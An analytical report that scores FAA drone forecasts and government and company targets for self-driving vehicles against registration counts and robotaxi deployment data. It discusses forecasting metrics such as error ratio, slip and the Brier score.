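# How well official forecasts predicted the adoption of drones and self-driving vehicles

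## What was forecast and how a forecast can be scored

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, and a self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that drives itself with no human ready to take over. Neither idea is new. General Motors exhibited a vision of highways full of self-driving cars in 1939. Commercial use began to look close only after about 2010, the year Google disclosed that it had been testing automated cars on public roads in California, with a safety driver in the seat. Since then regulators, trade bodies, market analysts, companies and academics have published many dated forecasts of how many drones and self-driving vehicles would be in use. Enough of the dates have now passed to compare the forecasts with the outcome. Forecasters counted different things and made different kinds of statements, so the comparison takes some care.

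### Drones and what people wanted from them

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates drones and forecasts their number, classes a drone as small if it weighs between 0.55 and 55 pounds. Since August 2016, a rule called Part 107 has let people fly small drones for business. The owner must register each aircraft, and the registration lapses after three years unless renewed. Hobbyists come under a separate law, which lets them cover all their drones with one registration. In American statistics, a "commercial drone" therefore usually means an aircraft on the Part 107 register, whatever its owner does with it.

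Among the hoped-for uses of drones, parcel delivery drew the most attention, with a small electric aircraft replacing a van and its driver. Delivery at scale requires flight beyond visual line of sight, meaning farther than the pilot can see, because a pilot who must watch every drone from the ground saves little labour. People also hoped to use drones for more ordinary jobs: photographing property, inspecting power lines, surveying building sites, spraying crops and finding missing people. Most of these jobs can be done with a pilot standing nearby, so they could start as soon as Part 107 allowed them.

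### Levels of driving automation

The usual vocabulary for road vehicles comes from SAE International, an engineers' standards body, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 to 5. The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system both steers and controls speed, but the person behind the wheel is still driving and "must constantly supervise", according to a chart in SAE's magazine (SAE 2022). At Level 3 the car drives itself in limited conditions, such as a traffic jam, and the human must take over on request. At Level 4 the conditions are still limited, but nobody has to take over. SAE's example is a local driverless taxi, which may have no pedals or steering wheel. A Level 5 car drives itself everywhere and in all conditions. John Krafcik, then head of Google's sister company Waymo, said in 2018 that Level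 5 would never exist.

Level 2 and Level 4 systems are better thought of as different products, although the numbering makes Level 4 look like an improved Level 2 and many forecasts treated it that way. The maker of a Level 2 system can leave the rare hard case to the driver, so a system that errs once in a thousand miles may still be worth buying. The same system would be useless as a driverless taxi. The customers also differ, since a Level 2 buyer pays for a more comfortable drive, whereas a robotaxi company (one that sells rides in self-driving vehicles) pays to remove the driver's wage. The number of Level 2 cars on the road therefore can't confirm a forecast about Level 4.

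Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels describe features rather than whole cars, so one car can offer Level 2 on a motorway and no automation on a side street. According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), a car is still self-driving if a remote assistant suggests a route, but not if a remote driver takes over the controls. Published forecasts are often unclear about these distinctions. *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, a 2023 review by Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues of American predictions about automated cars, had to infer the level from context where a source omitted it. The review calls a Level 4 car "self-driving" when it carries a safety driver and "driverless" when it does not, although the stricter definition treats a car with a safety driver as still being tested.

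### Five kinds of statement

People use the word "forecast" for at least five things, and a miss does not mean the same in each case.

A statistical projection carries a past trend forward. *Forecasts and projections*, guidance from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, distinguishes this from a forecast, which also accounts for expected changes in policy. *Population projections* (2026), from the French institute IPP, puts a projection in the form "if such trends continue". A projection can be faulted for bad data or a badly chosen trend, but not for missing a break in the trend that it did not set out to predict. This defence is weaker in a new market, where three or four years of early sales are hardly enough to establish a trend.

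A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption comes true. The FAA leaves proposed rules out of its drone forecasts until they become final, so those forecasts apply only under the rules in force when they were made. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, 2025) gives slow, medium and fast paths to 2050, all built on an S-curve model, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. The higher levels of automation had too little sales history to fit the curve, so the researchers tuned it to pass through adoption figures from earlier literature. The timing therefore came largely from other people's expectations. If a forecast's condition fails, the outcome doesn't test the forecast. The forecaster can still be faulted for choosing an implausible condition, and anyone who quotes the number without its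 condition can be faulted for the omission.

A target differs from a forecast because it describes what a government wants to happen, such as a given number of vehicles by a given year, perhaps with a plan for getting there. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, says that organisations too often set goals with "no forecasts for whether they are realistic". It is fair to blame a government for setting such a target or for doing nothing to reach it, but unfair to treat the target as a failed prediction unless ministers presented it as what they expected.

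A company's launch date is part plan, part goal and part sales pitch. The company knows its own engineering better than any outsider and decides when to launch, so a missed date is harder to excuse than an analyst's miss. But it also has reason to name an early date, to attract investors and recruits. It is fair to score launch dates as forecasts, but a miss may reflect the company's incentives more than its judgement.

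The last kind of forecast is a probability, such as a 30 percent chance of paid driverless rides in a given city by 2025. A single outcome can't prove a probability between 0 and 100 percent wrong, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts and a scoring rule that rewards honesty. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) explains that under such a rule, forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe. The Brier score meets this requirement by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Someone who believes the chance is 70 percent and says so can expect a penalty of 0.21, while saying 100 percent raises the expected penalty to 0.30. Without the squaring, the expected penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30, so exaggerating would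 improve the expected score.

### What to count

A forecast of "a million commercial drones by 2025" would have been nearly exact or more than twice too high, depending on which drones are counted. By the end of that year the FAA had registered 1,074,451 commercial drones in total, but only 424,516 of those registrations were still valid. For hobby drones, the FAA's estimates for the same year range from 0.41 million to 1.93 million, depending on how many aircraft it assigns to each owner and whether it includes owners whose registration has lapsed.

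New commercial registrations fell in 2025, from about 11,300 a month to 10,500, while the active register grew by 24,000 aircraft, so a forecast of yearly sales and a forecast of the fleet could have erred in opposite directions. Nobody has a full count of sales. American makers need not report their output, so the FAA uses imports as a guide. But one passage of the FAA document gives 42,000 small drones imported in 2025 and another gives 85,500, almost exactly double, which suggests that someone counted the shipments twice.

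The number of flights is the closest measure of drone use, but it is also the least accurately known, because operators don't have to report flights. The FAA surveys operators instead, and 22 percent of those it invited for 2025 replied. Among Part 107 respondents, 65.5 percent had made at least one flight for work, and the rest had flown only for fun or not at all. Among those who flew for work, operators with more than two registered aircraft averaged 341 work flights in the year, and the others averaged 69.

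For self-driving vehicles the units vary even more. Agrawal and colleagues collected 26 predictions of market share. Eleven gave a share of all vehicles on the road, and others gave a share of new cars, of miles driven or of world revenue. Six gave only phrases such as "critical mass". These units are hard to convert. If a country replaces one car in fifteen each year, and half of all new cars drive themselves from tomorrow, self-driving cars will make up about 3 percent of the fleet after one year and a third after ten. Their share of miles can be higher than their share of the fleet, because a robotaxi that works all day drives much farther than a private car that is usually parked.

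Robotaxi adoption can be counted in at least three sensible ways. The number of vehicles in service is the simplest count, but it includes idle vehicles. Paid rides measure demand. Driverless miles exclude miles driven with a safety driver aboard, so they distinguish a service from a long test.

### Error ratio and slip

The simplest score for a numerical forecast is the error ratio, which is the forecast divided by the actual figure. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact, 2 means it was twice the actual figure, and 0.5 means it was half. Percentage errors are more familiar, but they favor low forecasts. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) notes that a forecast of zero is never more than 100 percent wrong, while the percentage error of a forecast that is too high has no limit.

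The plain ratio of forecast to actual is also lopsided. If one forecast is twice the true figure and another is half of it, their ratios average 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the forecasts tend to be too high. Taking the logarithm of each ratio corrects this. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69 and that of 0.5 is −0.69, so the two misses count as equal in size and average zero. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) describes the general property that swapping forecast and actual leaves the size of the error unchanged.

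In a growing market the logarithm has a second use. If the forecaster starts from the right number and adoption grows exponentially, then, as Bosse and colleagues show for epidemics,

log error = (forecast growth rate − actual growth rate) × years ahead.

An error ratio of 2 after five years therefore means that the forecaster overestimated growth by about 14 percentage points a year (the natural log of 2, about 0.69, divided by 5). The same ratio after ten years means an overestimate of about 7 points a year.

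Forecasts of airline travel, which has decades of data, give some sense of how large forecast errors can be. FAA (2026) reports an average error in passenger numbers of 0.7 percent for the nearest year and 9.2 percent for the fifth, excluding forecasts for the pandemic years. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that FAA forecasts made between 2004 and 2014 were too high on average, by 15 percent five years ahead and 31 percent ten years ahead. An error ratio of 1.5 at five years would be poor for a forecast of airline passengers but respectable for a forecast of drones.

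The ratio of forecast to actual numbers is undefined when the actual number is zero, as the number of robotaxis was for years. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which scored language models' guesses at how many students complete academic programmes, had this problem in 209 of 608 cases and avoided it by adding one to both numbers. That works for small counts, but the result depends on the unit. If the forecast is 10,000 robotaxis and the actual number is zero, the adjusted ratio is 10,001 when counting single vehicles and 11 when counting in thousands.

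Time is the better measure there. Slip is the number of years between the date forecast for an event and the date it happened. If the event has not happened yet, the count runs to today and gives a minimum that grows every year. The economists Granger and Jeon (2003), in *Comparing forecasts of inflation using time distance*, similarly distinguished "vertical" error, in size, from "horizontal" error, in time. They found that the inflation model that did best on vertical error did much less well on horizontal error.

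In an invented example, two analysts each forecast in 2015 that 100,000 machines would be in use in 2020. One analyst studies a market that doubles every year, and the other studies one that grows by 2 percent a year.

| | Fast market | Slow market |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2020 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Actual in 2020 | 25,000 | 90,000 |
| Error ratio | 4 | 1.1 |
| Time until the market reaches 100,000 (slip) | 2 years | just over 5 years |

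Measured by ratio, the first analyst did very badly and the second was nearly right. Measured by slip, the order reverses, because the fast market passes 50,000 in 2021 and reaches 100,000 in 2022, while the slow one takes much longer to close a small gap. With steady growth, slip is the natural logarithm of the error ratio divided by the actual logarithmic growth rate (0.69 for a market that doubles each year), so fast growth turns large ratios into short delays. Real data can behave like the slow market. *S-TIME-DISTANCE* (2018) found that the gap in life expectancy between men and women in the European Union was under 7 percent in size but 26 years when measured as a time lag.

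Which score matters depends on who is using the forecast. An agency that hired enough inspectors in 2020 for 100,000 machines and found 25,000 has four times the staff it needs, and knowing that adoption was only two years late helps it little. A legislature deciding whether to write rules at all would care more about the delay.

### Which forecasts get scored

Even a perfect score is misleading if someone chose the forecasts after the outcomes were known. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an article for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) noticed that writers list a few seemingly prescient forecasts or a few bad failures, depending on whether they believe in long-range forecasting. He looked for systematic records instead but found little he could use. Many old forecasts were too vague to judge, or the data to check them no longer existed, and few stated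 how confident the forecaster was.

People also remember bold forecasts, and the successful ones are especially misleading. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, because someone who always predicts extremes will sometimes be right. Their evidence included three years of experts' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's summary, *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the experts with famous successes were the least accurate over the long run.

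Repetition adds to the distortion. Agrawal and colleagues found 100 articles that contained a timeline for automated cars, but most of the timelines were taken from other sources, so a single striking forecast could look like a consensus. They collected company forecasts from news reports and press releases without searching exhaustively, and journalists have little reason to report a cautious date. An annual official series has less of this problem because its unremarkable editions remain available along with the bold ones.

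Of the 26 market-share predictions, 23 concern 2028 or later, so they can't be scored yet. The forecasts that can be scored bias the record, because among forecasts published in the same year, those that expected the technology soonest come due first. In 2016, Nissan gave 2020 as the date for automated cars that could handle city driving and 2025 as the date for a driverless car on sale. When Agrawal and colleagues checked in September 2022, only the first date had passed.

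## US government drone forecasts against the register

The FAA has published annual forecasts for American drones since 2011, and every edition since 2019 has a table that runs five years ahead. In most of these editions, the agency also compares its previous forecast with the outcome. The editions are labeled by fiscal year, but the drone counts are for the end of December.

The FAA publishes a central forecast, which it calls the base case, along with a low and a high case. From 2017 to 2025, the base case for small commercial drones was in practice a forecast of cumulative registrations, so the table below compares it with actual cumulative registrations. Where an edition has two rows, the first is for the nearest year-end and the second is for the last year the edition covered.

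| Forecast year | Method | Target year | Forecast | Actual | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Estimate, no register | 2020 | 25,000 | 488,043 | 0.05 |
| 2012 | Estimate, no register | 2017 | 10,000 | 110,604 | 0.09 |
| 2016 | Estimate, no register | 2020 | 542,500 | 488,043 | 1.11 |
| 2017 | Nine months of registrations | 2021 | 442,000 | 622,055 | 0.71 |
| 2018 | 21 months of registrations | 2018 | 158,900 | 277,386 | 0.57 |
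| 2018 | | 2022 | 451,800 | 726,936 | 0.62 |
| 2019 | Registration trend, survey, judgement | 2019 | 400,000 | 385,450 | 1.04 |
| 2019 | | 2023 | 835,211 | 842,460 | 0.99 |
| 2020 | Same | 2020 | 506,776 | 488,043 | 1.04 |
| 2020 | | 2024 | 828,337 | 966,000 | 0.86 |
| 2021 | Same | 2021 | 589,463 | 622,055 | 0.95 |
| 2021 | | 2025 | 835,000 | 1,074,451 | 0.78 |
| 2022 | Same, plus renewal data | 2022 | 699,379 | 726,936 | 0.96 |
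| 2023 | Model of monthly registrations, survey, judgement | 2023 | 805,448 | 842,460 | 0.96 |
| 2024 | Same | 2024 | 951,000 | 966,000 | 0.98 |
| 2025 | Same | 2025 | 1,030,000 | 1,074,451 | 0.96 |

### Estimates made without a register

In 2011 the FAA expected 25,000 small drones in American airspace by 2020 and 30,000 by 2030, according to Garvey and Salerno's 2016 article in a business aviation magazine, *Seven Million UAS Predicted By 2030*. In 2012 the agency expected about 10,000 commercial drones within five years. Neither forecast accounted for the cheap camera drones that soon went on sale. The commercial register opened on 1 April 2016 and held 42,000 aircraft by December, more than the 2011 forecast for 2030.

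In March 2016, a week before the register opened, the FAA published two very different forecasts for 2020. In one, it predicted a fleet of 542,500 commercial drones. In the other, it predicted that yearly commercial sales would rise from 600,000 in 2016 to 2.7 million in 2020, and that hobby sales would bring the 2020 total to 7 million. *FAA Releases Aerospace Industry Forecast FY 2016-2036* (Price, 2016) copied the sales forecast from the agency's announcement.

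Press reports misread the 2.7 million as the number of drones flying. Garvey and Salerno made a similar mistake when they presented the 7 million as a revision of the 2011 forecast. The 2011 figure of 25,000 was for drones in operation, while the 7 million was for one year's sales.

The two 2016 forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. In a steady market, the fleet is roughly yearly sales multiplied by the average life of a drone. A fleet of 542,500 with sales of 2.7 million a year implies that a commercial drone lasts about ten weeks. The FAA now estimates from its operator survey that drones last around three years on average. With that lifespan, sales of 2.7 million a year would sustain a fleet of some 8 million. Owners registered about 94,000 commercial drones in 2020. The fleet forecast was only 11 percent too high, but the sales forecast was nearly 30 times too high if registrations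 are a fair guide to sales.

### What registration data changed

The FAA's forecasts at first became less accurate once it had a register. The 2017 and 2018 editions were both further off than the March 2016 estimate, which was made without one. The 2017 edition was the first to start from a real count. The agency's announcement, as printed in State Aviation Journal's *FAA Forecasts Continued Growth in Air Travel*, put the fleet at 42,000 at the end of 2016 and about 442,000 in 2021, for an error ratio of 0.71. (ENR's *FAA Predicts Surge in Commercial Drones* gives the base case once as 442,000 and once as 422,000, which would lower the ratio to 0.68.) The 2018 edition started from 110,604 drones and forecast 451,800 in 2022, for an error ratio of 0.62.

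The 2018 edition's forecast for the end of its own year also missed by a wider margin than that of any other edition since the register opened. It forecast 158,900 drones by the end of 2018, which required owners to register about 4,000 a month, slightly fewer than the 4,600 a month the FAA had seen up to then. Owners actually registered 14,600 a month. The FAA had less than two years of data, so it could not tell whether the earlier pace would last or increase.

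JD Supra, a legal news site, reported that the FAA's forecast assumed the limits on drone operations would not change. Those limits stayed in place throughout 2018, so a rule change does not explain the forecast's error.

In its *2019-2039 Aerospace Forecast*, the FAA acknowledged that it had fallen short "by almost 80 percent". The shortfall was 74 percent of the forecast, or 43 percent of the actual number. The agency then announced a much higher forecast, in which the fleet would triple from 277,386 in 2018 to 835,211 in 2023. It now based its forecasts on the registration trend, a survey of owners, outside industry forecasts and in-house research.

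That five-year forecast was less than 1 percent too low, the best result in the series, but this was partly luck. The FAA expected growth in registrations to speed up until 2021 and then slow sharply, with 166,000 drones added in 2021 and only 46,000 in 2023. Its figure for 2021 was 14 percent too high. The register then kept growing by more than 100,000 a year and caught up in the forecast's final year.

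### One year and five years ahead

Since 2019, the forecasts for the nearest year-end have missed by about 4 percent on average, and none by more than 6 percent. They were slightly too high in 2019 and 2020 and have been slightly too low every year since. In its 2023 edition and several others, the FAA judged its errors to be "within the bounds of reasonableness". That is fair, but the totals were not hard to predict, because cumulative registrations never fall and most of next year's total is already on the register when the FAA makes its forecast.

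Comparing the FAA's forecasts with a crude rule gives some idea of how hard the totals were to predict. Each year, the rule adds the previous year's increase to the latest total. From 2019 to 2025, it would have missed by 4.0 percent on average, compared with 3.9 percent for the FAA. The FAA clearly beat the rule only in 2019, when it correctly judged that the 2018 rush would not be repeated. From 2020 to 2025, the rule would have missed by 2.3 percent on average, compared with 3.9 percent for the FAA.

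The error is also larger when measured on the number of new drones, which is what the FAA had to predict. In its 2025 edition, the FAA forecast that the total would rise by 64,000 that year, but it rose by about 108,000. The forecast was therefore 4 percent too low for the total and 41 percent too low for the increase.

Five forecasts for the last year of their tables can now be checked, and their error ratios are 0.71, 0.62, 0.99, 0.86 and 0.78. The average absolute logarithm of these ratios corresponds to a typical miss of a factor of 1.28, compared with 1.04 at one year. The 2018 edition forecast that the register would grow by 32.5 percent a year, but it grew by 45.7 percent. The 2021 edition forecast growth of 11.3 percent a year, and the actual rate was 17.1 percent.

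All five forecasts were too low, and since 2020 this has been because the FAA assumed that the market was nearing saturation. In its 2021 edition, the FAA forecast that the register would grow by 101,000 drones in 2021, 76,000 in 2022 and 51,000 in 2025. Owners registered more than 100,000 a year throughout that period. The FAA forecast the same slowdown in every later edition and had to raise its figures each time. The text of several of these editions described the sector as being at an "inflection point" with powerful growth ahead, but the tables did not show that growth.

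The FAA's five-year forecast hardly changed, at 835,000 in the 2019 edition, 828,000 in the 2020 edition and 835,000 in the 2021 edition, while the target year moved from 2023 to 2025. The register had passed all three figures by the end of 2023. The crude rule would have been more accurate than the FAA on the last two forecasts, with ratios of 0.96 and 0.93, but much less accurate on the first, with a ratio of 1.32.

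These comparisons are not accurate to the percentage point, because the FAA changed how it counts registrations. Its total rose by 134,000 during 2021, from 488,043 to 622,055, but the FAA's 2022 edition reports an average of 8,500 new registrations a month in 2021, or 102,000 in total. The other 32,000 probably come from the change in counting. In 2021 the agency left cancelled registrations out of its totals, and from 2022 it counted every new registration ever made.

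Under the later rule, the total at the end of 2020 would have been about 520,000. The 2020 forecast would then have been 3 percent too low instead of 4 percent too high, and the forecast of new drones for 2021 would have been almost exact. The FAA has since revised other figures, including monthly registrations in 2024, which it put at 10,370 in the 2025 edition and at 11,300 a year later.

### How often the range held

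The FAA's low and high cases estimate how wrong its main forecast might be. The 2017 edition gave a very wide range for 2021, from 238,000 to 1.6 million, and the outcome of 622,055 fell inside it. The next editions with full tables gave narrower but still wide ranges. The 2019 edition's range for 2023 was 603,000 to 1.29 million, and the 2020 edition's range for 2024 was 598,000 to 1.2 million.

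The 2019, 2020 and 2021 editions contain 15 ranges, and cumulative registrations fell inside every one. This is a good result, though less impressive than 15 separate successes, because the ranges cover only seven different year-ends. The FAA also never said how likely it thought the outcome was to fall between its low and high cases, so nobody can tell whether the ranges were well judged or just too wide.

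The FAA's forecast ranges stopped being a useful measure of uncertainty in 2022, when the agency redefined the low case as a forecast of active registrations but kept the base and high cases as forecasts of cumulative ones. The gap between the low and high cases became enormous, but most of it came from the difference in definitions. The ranges left little room for error above the base case. In the 2022 edition, for example, the base case for that year was 699,000 and the high case was 729,000.

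Cumulative registrations have exceeded the high case in nine of the ten comparisons possible so far for the 2022 to 2025 editions. The exception was 2022, when the register ended about 2,000 below the high case. Active registrations exceeded the low case all ten times. The FAA was therefore too cautious on both counts, and its ranges no longer showed by how much.

### Why the two counts differ

Despite the three-year limit, no commercial registration expired in the first four and a half years of the register. A court had struck down the registration rule for hobbyists in May 2017, and Congress restored the FAA's authority that December. The FAA then extended every registration made before 12 December 2017 to 12 December 2020, so the first renewals, for about 800,000 hobby and commercial registrations, all fell due on the same day.

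Many owners did not renew. The hobby register shrank by more than 60 percent within two months. The commercial register shrank much less at first, but at the end of 2021 only about 328,000 of the 622,055 commercial registrations were still valid. The FAA suggested reasons for not renewing, including inertia, confusion about how long a registration lasts and a lack of work for the drone.

The FAA calculates the active total as a running sum. Each day it adds new registrations and late renewals and subtracts expiries and cancellations. On-time renewals don't change the total because those registrations are already counted. On 9 August 2021, for example, the FAA added 276 new owners and 46 late renewals to the hobby register and subtracted 263 expiries and 11 cancellations, a net gain of 48.

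The share of commercial registrations still valid fell from 53 percent at the end of 2021 to 40 percent at the end of 2025. Some decline is inevitable, because the number of drones ever registered only grows, while the active register loses aircraft every day. By the FAA's latest monthly averages, owners registered about 387,000 new commercial drones from 2023 to 2025, and the active register held 424,516 at the end of 2025. The active register therefore consists mostly of drones in their first three-year term, and it behaves much like a rolling three-year total of new registrations.

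### Two verdicts on the same forecasts

The choice of count reverses the verdict on all five of the forecasts that have reached the last year of their tables.

| Forecast year | Forecast | Target year | Ratio to cumulative | Ratio to active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 442,000 | 2021 | 0.71 | 1.35 |
| 2018 | 451,800 | 2022 | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| 2019 | 835,211 | 2023 | 0.99 | 2.31 |
| 2020 | 828,337 | 2024 | 0.86 | 2.13 |
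| 2021 | 835,000 | 2025 | 0.78 | 1.97 |

The 2021 forecast was 22 percent below cumulative registrations but nearly twice the number of active ones. The 2019 forecast was the most accurate against cumulative registrations and the least accurate against active ones. The cumulative total passed 442,000 in 2020, at least a year earlier than the 2017 forecast predicted, but the active total was still below that number at the end of 2025, four years after the forecast date. In the 2019 to 2021 editions, 15 forecast ranges contained the cumulative total. Twelve of them are for 2021 or later, when the FAA has an active count to compare, and that count is below the low case in all 12.

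The FAA's forecasts can reasonably be judged against the registration count they extended, and by that test they did fairly well. But the agency also presented the results as the size of the drone fleet, and its 2017 announcement described drones "in use". It had known since December 2017 that registrations would begin to lapse three years later, but its earlier forecasts followed only new registrations, as it acknowledged in 2022. People who read the forecasts as numbers of working drones, such as planners of low-altitude traffic or drone insurers, got figures for the years after 2022 that were about twice as high as they should have been.

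Neither count gives the exact number of working drones. If the average drone lasts about three years, most of the aircraft registered before 2023 are probably scrapped, lost or unused, and the cumulative total is far above the true fleet. The active total can be too high because it includes aircraft whose owners fly only for fun, or too low because it leaves out drones that owners still fly on a lapsed registration.

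Owners may have more aircraft than they register. In the FAA's 2025 survey, commercial operators with no more than two registered drones said they owned 3.4 on average and flew 2.8, though some of those may be hobby drones. In its 2024 edition, the FAA quoted an estimate by the market research firm Teal Group of 733,170 commercial drones in the United States in 2023. That is between the year's 361,000 active and 842,460 cumulative registrations, and closer to the cumulative figure.

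### The 2026 change of definition

In its 2026 edition, the FAA switched the base case from cumulative to active registrations so that drones would follow the same definition of an active fleet as the rest of its aviation forecasts. Cumulative registrations became the high case, which now assumes that no drone ever leaves service. The low case also forecasts active registrations but assumes a saturated market, while the base case assumes that some owners renew after their registration has expired.

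The change lowered the FAA's base case for 2029 from 1.18 million drones in the 2025 edition to 525,422, even though the agency had raised its forecast on a like-for-like basis. In February 2026 the GAO was still citing the older figure.

| Forecast for 2029 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative registrations | 1,180,000 (base) | 1,417,922 (high) | +20% |
| Active registrations | 413,000 (low) | 525,422 (base) | +27% |

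The FAA attributed the increase to new registrations in 2025, which had exceeded its forecast. One sentence of the 2025 edition gives the 2029 total as 1.118 million instead of 1.18 million, but the same sentence says this is 22 percent above the 2024 total, which fits only 1.18 million.

In its new base case, the FAA still expects new commercial registrations to fall, from about 126,000 in 2025 to 96,000 in 2026 and 73,000 in 2030. It has predicted a similar slowdown in every edition since 2021, each time too early. It has better reason to expect one now, because new registrations did fall in 2025 and drone imports fell much further. The first test will be the number of active registrations at the end of 2026, which the FAA forecasts at 457,437 in the base case and 443,860 in the low case.

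### Hobby drones

In its 2017 and 2018 editions, the FAA's forecasts were too high for hobby drones and far too low for commercial ones. The FAA forecast in the 2017 edition that the hobby fleet would grow from 1.1 million to more than 3.5 million by 2021, and in the 2018 edition that it would reach 2.4 million by 2022. It later estimated the fleet at 1.58 million in 2021 and 1.69 million in 2022, so the forecasts were about 2.2 and 1.4 times those estimates. When the 2019 edition came out, the trade news site DroneLife (2019) found the gap between the two sectors surprising, but not the growth itself.

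The FAA then overcorrected. It forecast 1.4 million hobby drones for 2023 and, in a 2020 announcement, 1.48 million for 2024. Both forecasts were about 21 percent too low. These error estimates are less certain than those for commercial drones because hobbyists register themselves, not each aircraft. The FAA estimates the number of hobby drones by multiplying the number of owners by an assumed number of drones per owner, recently 1.16.

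The cumulative count also hid a decline in the active hobby fleet, which the FAA estimated at about 607,000 in 2021, 455,000 in 2024 and 410,000 in 2025. The 2022 edition had forecast that the fleet would grow to 726,000 by 2025, an error ratio of 1.8. The FAA's base case was within 5 percent a year ahead in 2022 and 2023, but it used a cumulative total of owners and so gave no sign that hobbyists were leaving.

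The 2026 base case for hobby drones is hard to use. The FAA estimates the active fleet of 2025 at 1.59 million in the text and 1.55 million in the table. It says it calculated the first figure by multiplying 296,277 smaller owners by 2.8 drones each and 26,802 larger ones by 5.0, but that gives 0.96 million. To get 1.59 million, each owner would need about 4.9 drones, which is the survey average the FAA quotes elsewhere in the chapter. Until the agency explains the calculation, it is safer to rely on the direction of the fall it reports from 1.79 million in 2024 than on its size.

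### Pilots and large drones

The FAA also forecasts how many people will hold the certificate required to fly drones commercially. One of these forecasts was as accurate as any in the series. In 2018, the trade site Airport Technology reported that the agency expected the number of certified pilots to rise from 73,673 in 2017 to 301,000 in 2022. The actual 2022 figure was about 305,000. The FAA's forecast of the number of drones in 2022, from the same edition, was 38 percent too low.

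Later pilot forecasts were also too low. The 2021 edition forecast 351,000 pilots in 2025, but the FAA counted 493,396, a ratio of 0.71. Even the 2025 edition, looking one year ahead, was 12 percent too low. This is partly because the FAA derives the number of pilots from its drone forecast using a fixed ratio. In 2020 and 2021 it assumed 2.38 drones per pilot, so any shortfall in the drone forecast carried over to the pilot forecast.

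The agency now assumes 1.16 pilots for each active drone registration. This ratio again mixes a cumulative count with an active one, because the pilot figure includes every certificate issued since 2016, even those of people who have stopped flying. The new forecast of 628,600 pilots in 2030 is based on this mixed ratio.

Drones over 55 pounds need separate permission, and the FAA lists them on the register of ordinary aircraft. In 2020 the agency estimated that 206 were flying in the United States, mostly for government bodies, especially the Defense Department, and forecast 407 for 2024. By the end of 2024 the aircraft register alone listed more than 4,000, many of them crop sprayers. The forecast was about a tenth of that number, but the comparison is loose because the 2020 estimate came from flight records that included military aircraft, while the later count covers civil registrations.

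After that miss, the FAA forecast very fast growth. In 2024 it expected the number of large drones to grow from 2,311 to more than 24,000 by 2028. In 2026 it expected 55,509 by 2030.

The FAA's 2026 forecast gives two figures for its starting point, 8,637 aircraft and 8,295. The growth rate the FAA quotes, 46.3 percent a year, fits only the lower figure, so the FAA used that one. The edition also gives two totals for small drones imported in 2025. Its figures by country add up to 42,735, which supports the lower total.

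## Government targets for self-driving vehicles against deployment

Few governments forecast how many self-driving vehicles there would be. Most named a year by which such vehicles should be on the road, so the only available measure is usually how far deployment lagged the target year. That lag depends heavily on what counts as deployment, because one shuttle on a short fixed route and a taxi service in fifteen cities both put self-driving vehicles on the road. The scale of deployment in late 2026 helps put the target dates in context.

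### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo runs the largest American service. It operated in 15 US cities in October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*) and was providing more than half a million rides a week by November (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). Waymo supplied these figures and those for earlier dates.

| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week |
|---|---|
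| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| October 2024 | 150,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | 400,000 |
| November 2026 | 500,000 |

These figures are all round minimums, so the growth rates between them are approximate, but growth clearly slowed. Rides rose fivefold in the first eleven months and doubled in the next nineteen. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple its 2024 total.

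Waymo doesn't publish its exact fleet size, but Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. Bloomberg estimates that more than 1,200 are in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, with only dozens each in San Antonio and Denver (reproduced in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). About two thirds of the fleet works in three metropolitan areas, so a count of cities overstates how widely the service has spread.

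In late 2024 Waymo had about 700 vehicles. Its fleet has since grown about sixfold and its weekly rides a little more than threefold, so the average car now gives about 17 rides a day, down from about 30. Regulators' data from California show the same pattern. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But in the third quarter 47.9 percent of its miles there had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that Waymo may be positioning cars for new areas, or that it had not yet recovered from a pause in motorway service, but the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

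Waymo's freeway service has stopped twice in 2026. Waymo suspended it in May after cars drove into construction zones, and gradually restored it from late July. On 11 November, after further similar incidents, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Its cars still carry passengers on surface streets.

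Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller than Waymo's but is growing quickly. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported that Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car by late July and more than a million by 3 September. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reported that Tesla drove 558,000 such miles in its best week up to mid-October, compared with Waymo's average of 3.90 million a week between April and June.

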